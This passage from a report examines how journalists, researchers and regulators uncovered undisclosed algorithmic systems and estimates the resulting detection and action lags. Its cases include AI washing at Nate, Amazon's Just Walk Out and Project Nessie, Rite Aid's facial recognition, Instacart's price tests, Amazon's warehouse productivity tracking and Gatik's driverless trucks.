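Suppliers' marketing is the easiest evidence to get because it is public. Assad and colleagues learned from a2i's website that the company had sold its pricing software in Denmark since 2011, six years before the breaks they detected in Germany. A British competitor, Kalibrate, listed the Polish fuel chain Orlen as a customer, and Orlen also runs stations in Germany. But a customer list does not show that Orlen used the software in Germany or when it started, and suppliers like to make their lists look impressive.

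Job adverts can also point to undisclosed systems. An insurer that advertises for someone to "maintain our claims-scoring model" probably has one. An advert for someone to build the model shows only that the insurer wants one, and the insurer may never use it on real claims.

Patents are a slower source because applications normally stay secret for 18 months. Liang and colleagues tried to include patent applications in their study but had too few recent ones for this reason. A patent also describes something a company wants to protect, which may be quite different from the systems it uses.

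Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for its records. In Britain and under US federal law, the body normally has 20 working days to respond, but it often takes longer, and it can withhold trade secrets. These laws generally do not apply to private companies, so a request would produce records about the invented home insurer only if a public body, such as its regulator, held them. The person asking also has to know roughly what to ask for. Official purchasing records can help, but Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that these records can be late and selective.

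Lawsuits can produce far more detail because, during discovery, each side has to hand over relevant internal records. These may include the contract for a system, its settings and emails about its mistakes. Since discovery happens only after somebody has suspected enough to sue, it is much better for learning how a system works than for learning that it exists. Courts also often keep the most revealing records confidential.

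A leak can come at any time, even on the first day of a pilot. It requires someone who knows about the system, objects to it or finds it worth talking about, and will risk their job to do so. In the invented insurer's case, the leak came after 343 days, from a former employee who no longer had a job there to risk.

Documents and statistics work best together. Assad and colleagues relied on trade press coverage of a product launch to know that 2017 was the year to examine, and they needed price data to find out how the launch affected drivers.

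### When people do the work

Companies also claim to use AI when they do not, a practice known as AI washing. A researcher who relied on marketing would record such a claim as a deployment.

Nate, an American start-up founded around 2018, sold an app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in April 2025 that it had charged the founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. Prosecutors alleged that the share of purchases the app automated was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders by hand. They said Nate added simple bots in late 2021, though Saniger had repeatedly told people it did not use them.

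Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figures were a trade secret. If so, most of Nate's employees could not have told a reporter the true rate. Prosecutors would have to prove these accusations in court.

Customers had little chance of noticing, because someone who ordered trainers received them either way. Chen and colleagues would have had the same problem if a seller had hired enough people to watch competitors' prices all day. Tests of outward behaviour can show that a firm acts as if it has software, which is usually the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out people in a call centre doing the work.

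False claims of using AI can last as long as secret deployments. According to *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), a US Securities and Exchange Commission notice about its parallel case, Saniger marketed Nate's app as AI from spring 2019 to December 2022 and raised over $42 million. Investment Executive's *Startup CEO charged in AI washing case* reports that the practice had come to light before Nate ran out of money in January 2023. Charges followed in April 2025, so the action lag was more than two years.

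Amazon's Just Walk Out is a harder case, because the AI was real. Shoppers take goods and leave, and cameras and software work out the bill. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the system also relied on more than 1,000 remote workers, who labelled video to train the software and reviewed cases where it had failed. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* recounts that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales as of mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50.

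In April 2024, Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. The story about the workers spread widely, and many people took it to mean that workers in India had been watching shoppers on camera and writing up their bills. *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* quotes the company's reply: "Associates don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Amazon said that the software produced the receipts and that staff labelled footage to improve it, as is common with AI systems. Del Rey (2024) interviewed Dilip Kumar for *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, and Kumar also disputed the popular account of why the company was removing the system.

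Amazon's reply and the figure of 700 can both be right, because reviewers could check recordings after shoppers had gone home without watching live video. To judge how automated the system was, we would need to know how often reviewers changed the bill, since 700 reviews could have led to 700 corrections or seven. On the available evidence, Just Walk Out belongs on a list of AI deployments, but people were heavily involved in running it.

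In this case, the press also knew about the reviewers many months before most of the public did. In *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, Wayt wrote for The Information that the outlet's story was nearly a year old when it went viral. The figure dates from mid-2022, when neither the press nor the public knew about the reviewers.

### Speed, cost and blind spots

The delays below come from single studies or cases, so they show what has happened and not what is typical.

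| Method | Delay in these cases | Main cost | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in behaviour (Assad and colleagues) | About three years from adoption to the first paper | Years of detailed data, cheap only if someone already publishes them | Systems in use before the data begin, or whose effects build up slowly |
| Price tracking (Chen and colleagues) | At least 6 to 16 months | Weeks of automated checks, and no help from the company | Personal prices, and software that ignores competitors |
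| Text statistics (Liang and colleagues and later studies) | From two months after the text was collected to more than two years after AI use took off | Low, and easy to repeat every month | Which organisation's system makes decisions, and AI text that people have rewritten |
| Documents and insiders | From days to many years | A reporter's or lawyer's time, and sometimes an insider's job | Systems that nobody wrote about, sued over or leaked |

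Statistical analysis of text is the cheapest method to keep running. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose checking a fixed set of government sources every month and treating any rise in these statistics as a reason to investigate further, for example through interviews or purchasing records. They also point out that publishing the results could encourage officials to disguise their AI use, which would make the method less reliable as more people used it.

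None of the statistical methods would be much use for detecting the invented insurer's software, because it sets no public prices and publishes no text. The rise in the refusal rate might well show up as a break, but only in the insurer's own records. Unless a regulator or court obtains those records, outsiders depend on the supplier's slides or a former employee. Outsiders have the same problem when an AI developer uses its own model internally, and in that case there may be no supplier's slides to find.

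## Retail: pricing tests and facial recognition

Some retailers have used AI for years before outsiders noticed, even though it should be easier to spot in a shop than in an insurer's claims department, because anyone can walk in or look up a price. The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition on its customers for nearly eight years before the public learned of it. Amazon launched its pricing tool, Project Nessie, at least eight years before the first known press account of it. The grocery app Instacart tested different prices on its users for two or three years before a group of volunteers compared their screens.

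### Rite Aid's watchlist

According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition from October 2012 to July 2020 (WHYY, *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*). It began with a pilot in a small number of shops. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid did not measure how often the system was wrong before, during or after the pilot.

Rite Aid's system compared customers' faces with a watchlist. Staff added people they suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, using stills from security cameras, phone photos and sometimes pictures of driving licences. The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras were set up to photograph everyone who came in, and the software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees got an alert on their work phones with both pictures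 and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a near-certain match from one that had barely passed the threshold.

A long watchlist produces false alerts even if the software is rarely wrong. Suppose it wrongly matched one pair of faces in ten million. With 20,000 people on the list, a shop with 1,000 visitors a day would make 20 million comparisons and get about two false alerts a day.

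The error rate of Rite Aid's facial recognition system is unknown, because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. They still recorded thousands of false matches. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. Another, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in shops in or near Los Angeles. The FTC says this second picture accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, which implies more than 20,000 alerts across the chain in at most eleven weeks.

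The FTC alleges that Rite Aid employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another shop they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid shops.

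Some of these customers complained to Rite Aid, and several blamed racial profiling. They had little chance of connecting their treatment to software, because Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and, according to the complaint, instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. After the pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

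Reuters found the system largely by visiting shops. Its reporters went to all 75 Rite Aid shops in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020 and found facial recognition in 33 of them, according to Gizmodo Australia. Reuters published its investigation on 28 July 2020. The text, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (2020), gave the number of shops with the system as 200 and described exchanges with the company going back to February. The reporters therefore probably knew by some point between October 2019 and February 2020, 6.9 to 7.4 years after deployment began, and the public found out after 7.7 to 7.8 years.

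Fortune (2023) credits the investigation with making Rite Aid abandon the system. The FTC filed its complaint on 19 December 2023, almost three and a half years later, so it could only punish past use and restrict future use. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The FTC also required it to delete the photos and any algorithms derived from them, and to notify customers if it uses a similar system in future.

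Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations and was glad to have settled. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that the company also said it had ended the programme before the FTC started investigating. Because of the settlement, no court tested the FTC's account of the harms. The existence and scale of the system are better established, since Rite Aid confirmed both to Reuters.

The FTC also had unusual access to Rite Aid throughout. After an earlier data security case, a November 2010 FTC order required the company to commission an independent assessment every two years and to hand over compliance documents on request. But the assessments were about how well Rite Aid protected personal information, so an assessor could perhaps have completed one without asking what the cameras in the shops were for.

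### Amazon's Project Nessie

Amazon normally lowered its prices to match the cheapest rival, and many rivals used software that followed Amazon's prices. The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint against Amazon that the company used Project Nessie to exploit this by predicting which rivals would follow if Amazon raised a price.

Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a kettle for $24. Nessie predicts that the rival will follow an increase, so Amazon raises its price to $26. Amazon keeps the higher price if the rival's software matches it and returns to $24 if it doesn't, according to GeekWire, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The FTC alleges that Amazon thought the risk worthwhile as long as rivals followed at least 20% of the time. That makes sense if a failed increase loses a few sales before Amazon reverses it and a successful one keeps earning money for much longer.

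Shoppers had almost no way to notice. Someone who checked the kettle's price elsewhere would also find it at $26 and conclude that this was the normal price. Amazon also limited and rotated the products involved. In August and September 2015, when the FTC says Nessie was already running, Chen and colleagues collected Amazon prices for their study of automated sellers. They compared sellers within Amazon, so they would not have seen other shops following Amazon's prices.

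The FTC alleges that in April 2018 alone, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items priced by Nessie. It attributes over $1 billion of extra profit between 2016 and 2018 to the tool and says this figure comes from Amazon's calculations. The estimate for 2015 was another $363 million. None of these sums includes what shoppers overpaid at rivals that followed Amazon's prices.

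The FTC also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off when people were more likely to notice it, including during the Christmas shopping season and Prime Day, its annual sale. Amazon turned it off and on at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. In January 2017 it ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays to make up for lost profit. Fortune (2023) quotes the FTC's claim that Amazon turned the tool back on "when it thinks that no one is watching". The internal explanation quoted in the complaint, "increased media focus and customer traffic", is more ambiguous. Only the media focus concerns publicity, and a retailer might have ordinary commercial reasons to avoid raising prices during its busiest weeks.

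Amazon gave GeekWire a very different description of Nessie, saying the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices so low that they were "unsustainable". It said Nessie ran for a few years on some products and did not work as intended, and that the company scrapped it. Former employees gave the Wall Street Journal an example of the problem. When Target held a sale, Amazon and other shops would match the price, and after the sale ended they would all stay at the low price because they were still matching one another.

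The two accounts partly overlap, since a company escapes such a spiral by raising a price and hoping that rivals follow. They conflict over which products Amazon used the tool on and whether it worked. The FTC alleges that Amazon raised prices on products it was already selling at a profit, and quotes an Amazon estimate that Nessie added $334 million to profits in 2018. If that estimate is genuine, it is hard to see how the tool failed. The FTC also alleges that Amazon merely paused Nessie in 2019, when regulators were scrutinising the company, and that a senior executive asked about reviving "our old friend Nessie" in January 2022.

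Nessie's start date is less certain than Rite Aid's. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that testing began in 2010, while the unsealed complaint dates the first experiments only to "the early 2010s" and Nessie's deployment to 2014. The better date is 2014, because Amazon built Nessie from the results of the early experiments, which suggests that it was a separate system. There is a case for using the earlier date, since those experiments involved higher prices for real products.

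The name Nessie was public long before anyone outside Amazon explained the tool. A 2018 post on Amazon's blog called it a system for monitoring "spikes or trends" on the company's site, a description that would have led few readers to suspect price increases. The journalist Jason Del Rey later covered Project Nessie in his book *Winner Sells All*. On 26 September 2023, the day the FTC filed its complaint, he posted an extract from his new book and remarked that Amazon's reply to him did not necessarily fit the FTC's allegations. EcomCrew reproduced the post in *Did Amazon Really Make More Than $1B From Using a Secret Algorithm*.

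Del Rey therefore named Nessie before the FTC did, though probably only by months. GeekWire wrote that the complaint accused Amazon "for the first time publicly" of using a secret algorithm called Nessie to compete unfairly. That can be true even though the book had already named Nessie, because the accusation was new. The FTC had to redact most of the details at first, since companies get a chance to argue that such material is a trade secret. About a week later, The Wall Street Journal reported how the tool allegedly raised prices. The fuller complaint became public on 2 November, 37 days after the original.

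If the book came out in 2023 before the complaint, the detection lag for the press was between 8.0 and 9.7 years. The FTC's lag is much harder to estimate. The agency was already investigating Amazon when the company paused Nessie in 2019, but it could have learned of the tool at any time from then until it filed the complaint.

The case is still waiting for trial. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives the start date as 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides later argued over whether to keep that date. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, the date was still in place at the end of November 2026, after both sides had answered each other's last major pretrial requests. A judge will decide the case without a jury. The case covers Amazon's rules for independent sellers as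 well as Nessie. Law360 reports that New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their own state-law claims over the tool in March 2025.

### The same groceries on 193 screens

Instacart lets people order groceries from supermarkets for delivery or collection. In September 2022 it announced that it had bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments. Tests on individual grocery items began in 2023. One shopper might see a box of crackers for $3.99 and another might see the same box at the same shop for $4.89.

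Instacart advertised the Eversight software to retailers on its website and told them that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". Its chief executive discussed the pricing algorithms on a call with investors in November 2024. The first public traces of the system therefore predate the tests, but shoppers rarely read a supplier's sales pages, and none of this showed which prices anyone was getting.

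In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, ran five pricing tests with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, covering three Safeway shops and two Target shops. Volunteers around the country joined four of the tests by video call, and volunteers for the fifth sat together in a conference room in Washington. In each test, everyone chose the same shop in the app and added the same 18 to 20 items to their basket at the same time. They then took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

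This design rules out most innocent explanations, such as a price change between two visits or higher costs at one shop. The volunteers also used the shop's own address, so delivery distance could not affect the price.

The researchers found more than one price for 74% of the items, and as many as five for some. The highest price for these items was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost between $3.99 and $4.79. The total for a whole basket varied by about 7%.

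Some of the differences were in the discounts. Everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some shoppers seemed to be getting a better deal than others while paying the same price.

Although 437 people took part, the researchers could analyse only 193 submissions, because others had incomplete screenshots or the wrong size of cereal. The exclusions make little difference to the main finding, since two accurate submissions are enough to show that a price varies. They do make the percentages less precise, and because the researchers chose the shops and items, 74% is not an estimate for Instacart as a whole. In a smaller check that November, 88 volunteers looked at two products from 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

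The study's figure of about $1,200 a year in costs for a family of four comes from applying the 7% to the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. But 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive basket. A family would lose $1,200 only if it always got the highest prices and would otherwise always have got the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families would get a mix of high and low prices.

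Instacart said that it assigned prices at random and used no personal or demographic data, although brands that advertise on the app could use behavioural data to target discounts. The volunteers' results were consistent with this, since age, income, sex, race and previous use of Instacart did not explain who saw which price. However, the study had 193 people and no shopping history for the Safeway volunteers, so it could have missed a small effect.

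Instacart also said that only ten retailers ran such tests, that retailers set their own prices, and that most customers saw the standard price. The last claim is compatible with the study, in which 62% of volunteers at the Seattle Safeway saw the highest price for Wheat Thins crackers. That may have been the standard price, with everyone else getting a discount.

The claim that retailers set the prices did not hold for Target. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices on the platform. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. It also acknowledged testing how large that charge should be, so a customer who complained to Target about the price of pasta would have contacted the wrong company.

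Groundwork Collaborative published the results on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the price tests 13 days later, on 22 December. The public's detection lag was 1.9 to 2.9 years, depending on when in 2023 the tests began. Counted from the purchase of Eversight, it would be under three and a half years. The researchers knew roughly three months before the public did, and spent part of that time asking the companies for comment.

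### Rules on personalised pricing

Regulators were interested in this kind of software before anyone tested Instacart. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to provide information about surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to decide what to charge each customer. The FTC's preliminary report found that intermediaries could set different prices using detailed data about individuals. The Trump administration then shelved the investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative.

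New York passed the first American law requiring companies to disclose when they use algorithms and personal data to set prices. With some exemptions, they must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice does not have to explain which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. The law also does not require a notice for random price tests that use no personal data. If Instacart's account is accurate, its tests used none, so a New Yorker could have been in one without seeing the notice.

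By the time of the study, lawmakers in Congress and several states, including Georgia, Illinois and Pennsylvania, had proposed going further. A bill in Congress would ban companies from using automated systems to set individual prices or wages from personal data, with an exception for loyalty schemes and other broad discounts. The sponsors of a similar Colorado bill withdrew their support after industry opposition. California senators narrowed their state's bill to grocery shops that use personal information to raise prices, and its sponsor postponed it until 2026.

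At the end of October 2026, Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reported that the FTC was launching a surveillance pricing investigation as the delivery company DoorDash was planning to buy Instacart for about $17 billion. That was more than ten months after Groundwork Collaborative's study, and an investigation alone does not end the action lag.

### Why Instacart's tests came out sooner

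The table counts the action lag from when the public or press knew, because the FTC's own date of awareness is uncertain.

| Case | Deployment began | Press or public knew | Detection lag | First formal action | Action lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | October 2012 | 28 July 2020 | 7.7–7.8 years | 19 December 2023 | 3.4 years |
| Project Nessie | 2014 | 2023, by 26 September | 8.0–9.7 years | 26 September 2023 | Under 9 months |
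| Instacart | 2023 | 9 December 2025 | 1.9–2.9 years | Unclear | Unclear |

The FTC had been investigating Amazon for about four years or more, and it did most of that work before the public had heard of Nessie. The tool's short action lag therefore does not mean that the FTC moved quickly.

Instacart's tests were the easiest of these systems to expose without inside help. Different customers saw different prices on their screens at the same moment, so a group of volunteers could document the differences in an hour. Nessie's prices were just as public, but it made prices at different shops rise together, so shoppers could not detect it by comparing prices. Explaining what it did required former employees who talked to reporters and a regulator with the power to demand internal documents.

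Visibility can't be the whole explanation. Reporters could identify Rite Aid's equipment by walking into its shops, yet nobody did so systematically for about seven years. A similar group of volunteers could have tested Instacart in 2023, but by 2025 people had more reason to try. Grocery prices were Americans' top cost worry, state legislatures were debating algorithmic pricing, and Instacart's marketing described what to look for. Reporters investigating Rite Aid had no sales page to start from, because the company had told its staff to keep quiet.

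If the FTC is right about Amazon, customers with far more data than a grocery shopper can also miss a pricing system. On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon over its advertising auctions, alleging that it secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set prices, as Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports. Many advertisers track what they pay for each click and what they sell as a result. Amazon (2026) replied that the average cost per click on its main search adverts stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, and that advertisers bid according to results, not descriptions of how an auction works. This disputes the claim of harm, but it also suggests why advertisers might not notice a change in the auction. The table omits the case because the alleged conduct has no firm start date.

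Part of Instacart's short lag is simply arithmetic. Its tests began in 2023, so nobody could have discovered them after seven years by now.

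## Logistics: warehouses, trucks and freight brokers

Logistics companies publicise their robots and self-driving trucks, which people can see in a warehouse or on the road. They reveal much less about the software that measures workers and warns those who are too slow. Amazon bought a maker of warehouse robots in 2012, two years before it began installing the machines. The public did not learn until 2019 that Amazon's software also generated dismissal notices, and injury rates in warehouses with robots took about as long to become public.

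### How Amazon's software warned workers

Amazon's warehouse workers scan the items they handle, so the company can calculate how fast each of them works. Journalists had known for years that the company used such figures to pressure workers. The Los Angeles Times (2011) interviewed 20 current and former workers at a Pennsylvania warehouse, who described frequent reprimands over productivity and threats of dismissal. Outsiders did not know how much of this process was automated.

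A dispute over one dismissal revealed to the public how Amazon automatically tracked and fired warehouse workers. A worker at its Baltimore warehouse complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, that Amazon had sacked them for legally protected activity. On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon replied that the worker had been too slow, and explained the company's rules. The Verge, a technology news site, obtained the letter and made it public on 25 April 2019 in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019).

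In a letter quoted by the NZ Herald, the lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". A worker who received two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, within 12 months automatically got a termination notice. The system also recorded "time off task", the periods when a worker scanned nothing. Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers in Baltimore for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce there, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

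Managers could not change the target rates, but they could override a notice if someone had applied the policy incorrectly. They also checked why workers were away from their stations and could stop a warning if the reason satisfied them, as KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes. The Baltimore worker received three termination notices and lost their job with the third. They appealed against the first and got retraining instead. The second came around Prime Day, and the warehouse let it expire because it was too busy to lose anyone.

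Amazon said it was "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system". It said its outside lawyer had made mistakes and that it was correcting the record with the NLRB. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the software apparently produced the notices and people decided, at least sometimes, whether to act on them. "Fired by a robot" therefore overstates what happened in Baltimore, but a manager who thought the target was unreasonable had little power to help the worker.

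Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), an internal document for a warehouse in New York, gives managers a larger role in issuing warnings for time off task. A software tool adds up every gap of at least five minutes and shows each manager which worker has the highest total. Before issuing a warning, the manager must ask the worker for an explanation and deduct time lost to genuine obstacles. A remaining total of 30 to 59 minutes in a day leads to a first written warning, 60 to 119 minutes to a final one, and two hours to dismissal.

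Suppose the tool shows 110 minutes for someone with no earlier warnings. The manager deducts 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each of two paid breaks, which leaves 64 minutes and a final written warning. If the manager also accepts that a tracking fault accounted for ten minutes, the total falls to 54 and the worker gets a first written warning instead. The manager's judgement affects which warning the worker gets, but the software has already selected whom to question.

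Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) gave more detail, drawing on records that Amazon had handed over in another NLRB case. In the year to April 2020, the company issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" (including warnings, suspensions and firings) at a Staten Island warehouse with about 5,300 employees. That is about 2.5 per employee, though staff turnover would have spread them over more people. A warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, issued about 3.6 per employee, and one in North Haven, Connecticut, about one. One worker in Carteret, New Jersey, was reprimanded at 2:57 a.m. for being off task for six minutes earlier in the same shift.

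Amazon told Reuters that these write-ups did not reflect its current policies and that in 2021 it had begun averaging time off task over a longer period. It also said less than a quarter of its feedback was critical and most of that concerned attendance. Reuters could not check those figures without the full records.

The earliest dismissals in the Baltimore letter date from August 2017, so the public learned of the software at least 1.6 years after it came into use. The software may be older, since Reuters saw notices going back to 2015, but it is not clear whether software generated them.

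The NLRB knew 233 days before the public did, but it was examining whether Amazon had retaliated against a worker, not whether software should write dismissal notices. NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), a page on the agency's website, lists a Baltimore charge filed on 1 August 2018. The agency approved the charge's withdrawal on 13 September, nine days after the lawyer's letter. The place and dates suggest this is the same dispute. The listing was public, but it mentions only retaliation, discharge and discipline.

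### California's quota law

California took the first formal action on 22 September 2021, 2.4 years after The Verge's report, when its governor approved *AB 701*. The law covers warehouse quotas whether or not software sets them. Large warehouse employers must tell each worker in writing how many tasks to complete in a given time and what may happen if they fall short. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal breaks or using the toilet. Workers who believe a quota has made them miss breaks can demand the last 90 days of their own speed data.

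The state first had to find out which employers used quotas. The *AB 701 Legislative Report* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office describes how officials combined employment data, injury data and complaints into a list of 1,105 warehouse employers. In September and October 2022, they wrote to every employer on the list to ask for its quotas. Only 361 replied, so inspectors started visiting the rest and had reached 654 by late December. The office had also received 168 reports of violations, 68 of which alleged that an employer had not described its quotas. The report lists no fines for that first year.

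California fined Amazon $5,901,700 in May 2024, five years after The Verge's report (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million*, 2024). The fines covered 59,017 violations at two warehouses between 20 October 2023 and 9 March 2024, at $100 each (Athrappully, 2024). They were among the first under the law. An advocacy group quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon fined nearly $6 million for violations at Inland Empire warehouses* (2024) said the state had imposed $7.8 million in penalties since September 2023, including Amazon's.

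California fined Amazon for not telling workers their quotas. Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas and judges each worker over a long period against the whole site's performance. The labor commissioner said this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. A target that depends on colleagues' speed is hard to write down as one number, because it rises when they work faster. One worker at the Moreno Valley warehouse said her manager had told her she was in the bottom 5%, a ranking that someone will always have however fast everyone works. Amazon appealed and was still waiting for a hearing in June 2024.

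Other states have copied the law. *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2025) announced Washington's first citations under its version, against a Safeway warehouse that often tracked workers' toilet breaks to the minute. The fines totaled just over $26,000. Rhode Island is the latest state to require quota notices, according to *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* by the law firm Littler.

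Workers elsewhere may still know little about how Amazon calculates their targets. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes a British worker who had to meet a target set by an algorithm without knowing how it worked. In Canada, details of the software came from leaked pages of an internal Amazon wiki (PressProgress, *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*).

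### Visible robots, hidden injuries

Amazon publicly bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and, according to Gizmodo, began installing the robots in its warehouses in 2014. The robots carry shelves to workers, who stand at a station and pick out the items. The detection lag for the robots' existence was therefore zero, but outsiders could not tell from watching a robot whether it made the work safer.

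In an interview shown in PBS Wisconsin's *Leaked records show Amazon misled public on warehouse safety*, Jeff Wilke, then one of Amazon's two chief executives under Jeff Bezos, argued that robots "make the job safer" because people don't have to walk as far. Amazon would not disclose its injury numbers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that collects injury records, would not release them either.

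Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, got around both refusals by asking hundreds of current and former workers to request the records for their own warehouses. It obtained records for 23 of Amazon's 110 fulfilment centres and published its findings on 25 November 2019 in *Amazon's internal injury records expose the true toll* (Evans, 2019). Serious injuries were more than twice as common at the 23 centres in 2018 as across the warehouse industry, and four to six times as common at some of them. These centres may not have been typical, since workers at dangerous ones had more reason to help.

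Reveal's second article, on 29 September 2020, used a much larger set of internal records. The records covered every week from 2016 to 2019 at more than 150 warehouses, according to NextDraft's *Cardboard Stiff*. Reporters could now compare Amazon's warehouses, and those with robots had higher rates of serious injury. The company's overall injury rate rose every year. Amazon had aimed to cut it by 20% in 2018 and by 5% in 2019, and missed both targets.

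Faster work is a plausible explanation. Robitzki recounts in *Workplace Cruelty* that Amazon raised quotas from about 100 items an hour to nearly 400 when robots brought the shelves to workers. Workers walked less but repeated the same movements far more often.

Amazon had also defended its safety record by citing its "diligent record-keeping", which it said proved that injuries did not increase in busy periods. The records Reveal obtained showed that the problem was particularly acute during Prime week and the Christmas peak. Careful record-keeping could make Amazon look worse than competitors that record fewer of their injuries, but it could not easily explain the extra injuries at Amazon's warehouses with robots, unless those warehouses also kept better records than its others. The comparison between warehouses still does not prove that robots caused the extra injuries, because Amazon's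 older warehouses were less likely to have robots and may have differed in other ways.

Later figures support the view that Amazon's warehouses are unusually dangerous, although they do not isolate the effect of robots. In 2020, serious injuries were about twice as likely there as in other companies' warehouses, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*. The union-backed Center later calculated that Amazon employed 35% of US warehouse workers in 2023 and accounted for 53% of the industry's serious injuries. That is about 2.1 times as many serious injuries per worker as at other companies.

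A Senate inquiry found stronger evidence about the pace of work. In 2021, an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand estimated that a worker picking items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury increased. Amazon never set such a limit, because of the possible effect on "customer experience", according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. If each item takes one such movement, someone picking 400 items an hour would pass 1,940 in under five hours.

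The delay between the robots' arrival and public awareness of the injuries was 4.9 to 5.9 years if measured to Reveal's first article, or 5.7 to 6.7 years if measured to the first broad comparison of warehouses with and without robots. Amazon knew of the problem much earlier; a former senior safety manager told Reveal that "we realized early on there was an issue".

### Driverless trucks

A company can also announce a self-driving truck without the public knowing when it began driving itself. In 2019 Gatik, a start-up that automates short freight routes, began moving customers' orders for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas. At first each truck carried a safety driver and a second operator, according to Axios' *Walmart route in NW Arkansas goes driverless* (2021). On 15 December 2020, a Walmart executive announced that the trucks would go driverless (Ward, 2020).

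Gatik removed the safety driver in August 2021, according to the press release (Gatik, 2021), but the companies did not announce this until 8 November. The detection lag was therefore between 69 and 99 days. Waiting gave the companies two or three months of successful runs to advertise. If something had gone wrong, they could also have put the driver back without retracting an announcement.

The press release called the deliveries "fully driverless", but a Gatik employee still sat in the passenger seat with access to an emergency brake, and another vehicle followed the truck. Crowe (2021) pointed this out the same day in *Gatik autonomous box trucks hit new milestone with Walmart*. Other motorists might not have noticed the change, since somebody was still sitting in the front of the truck.

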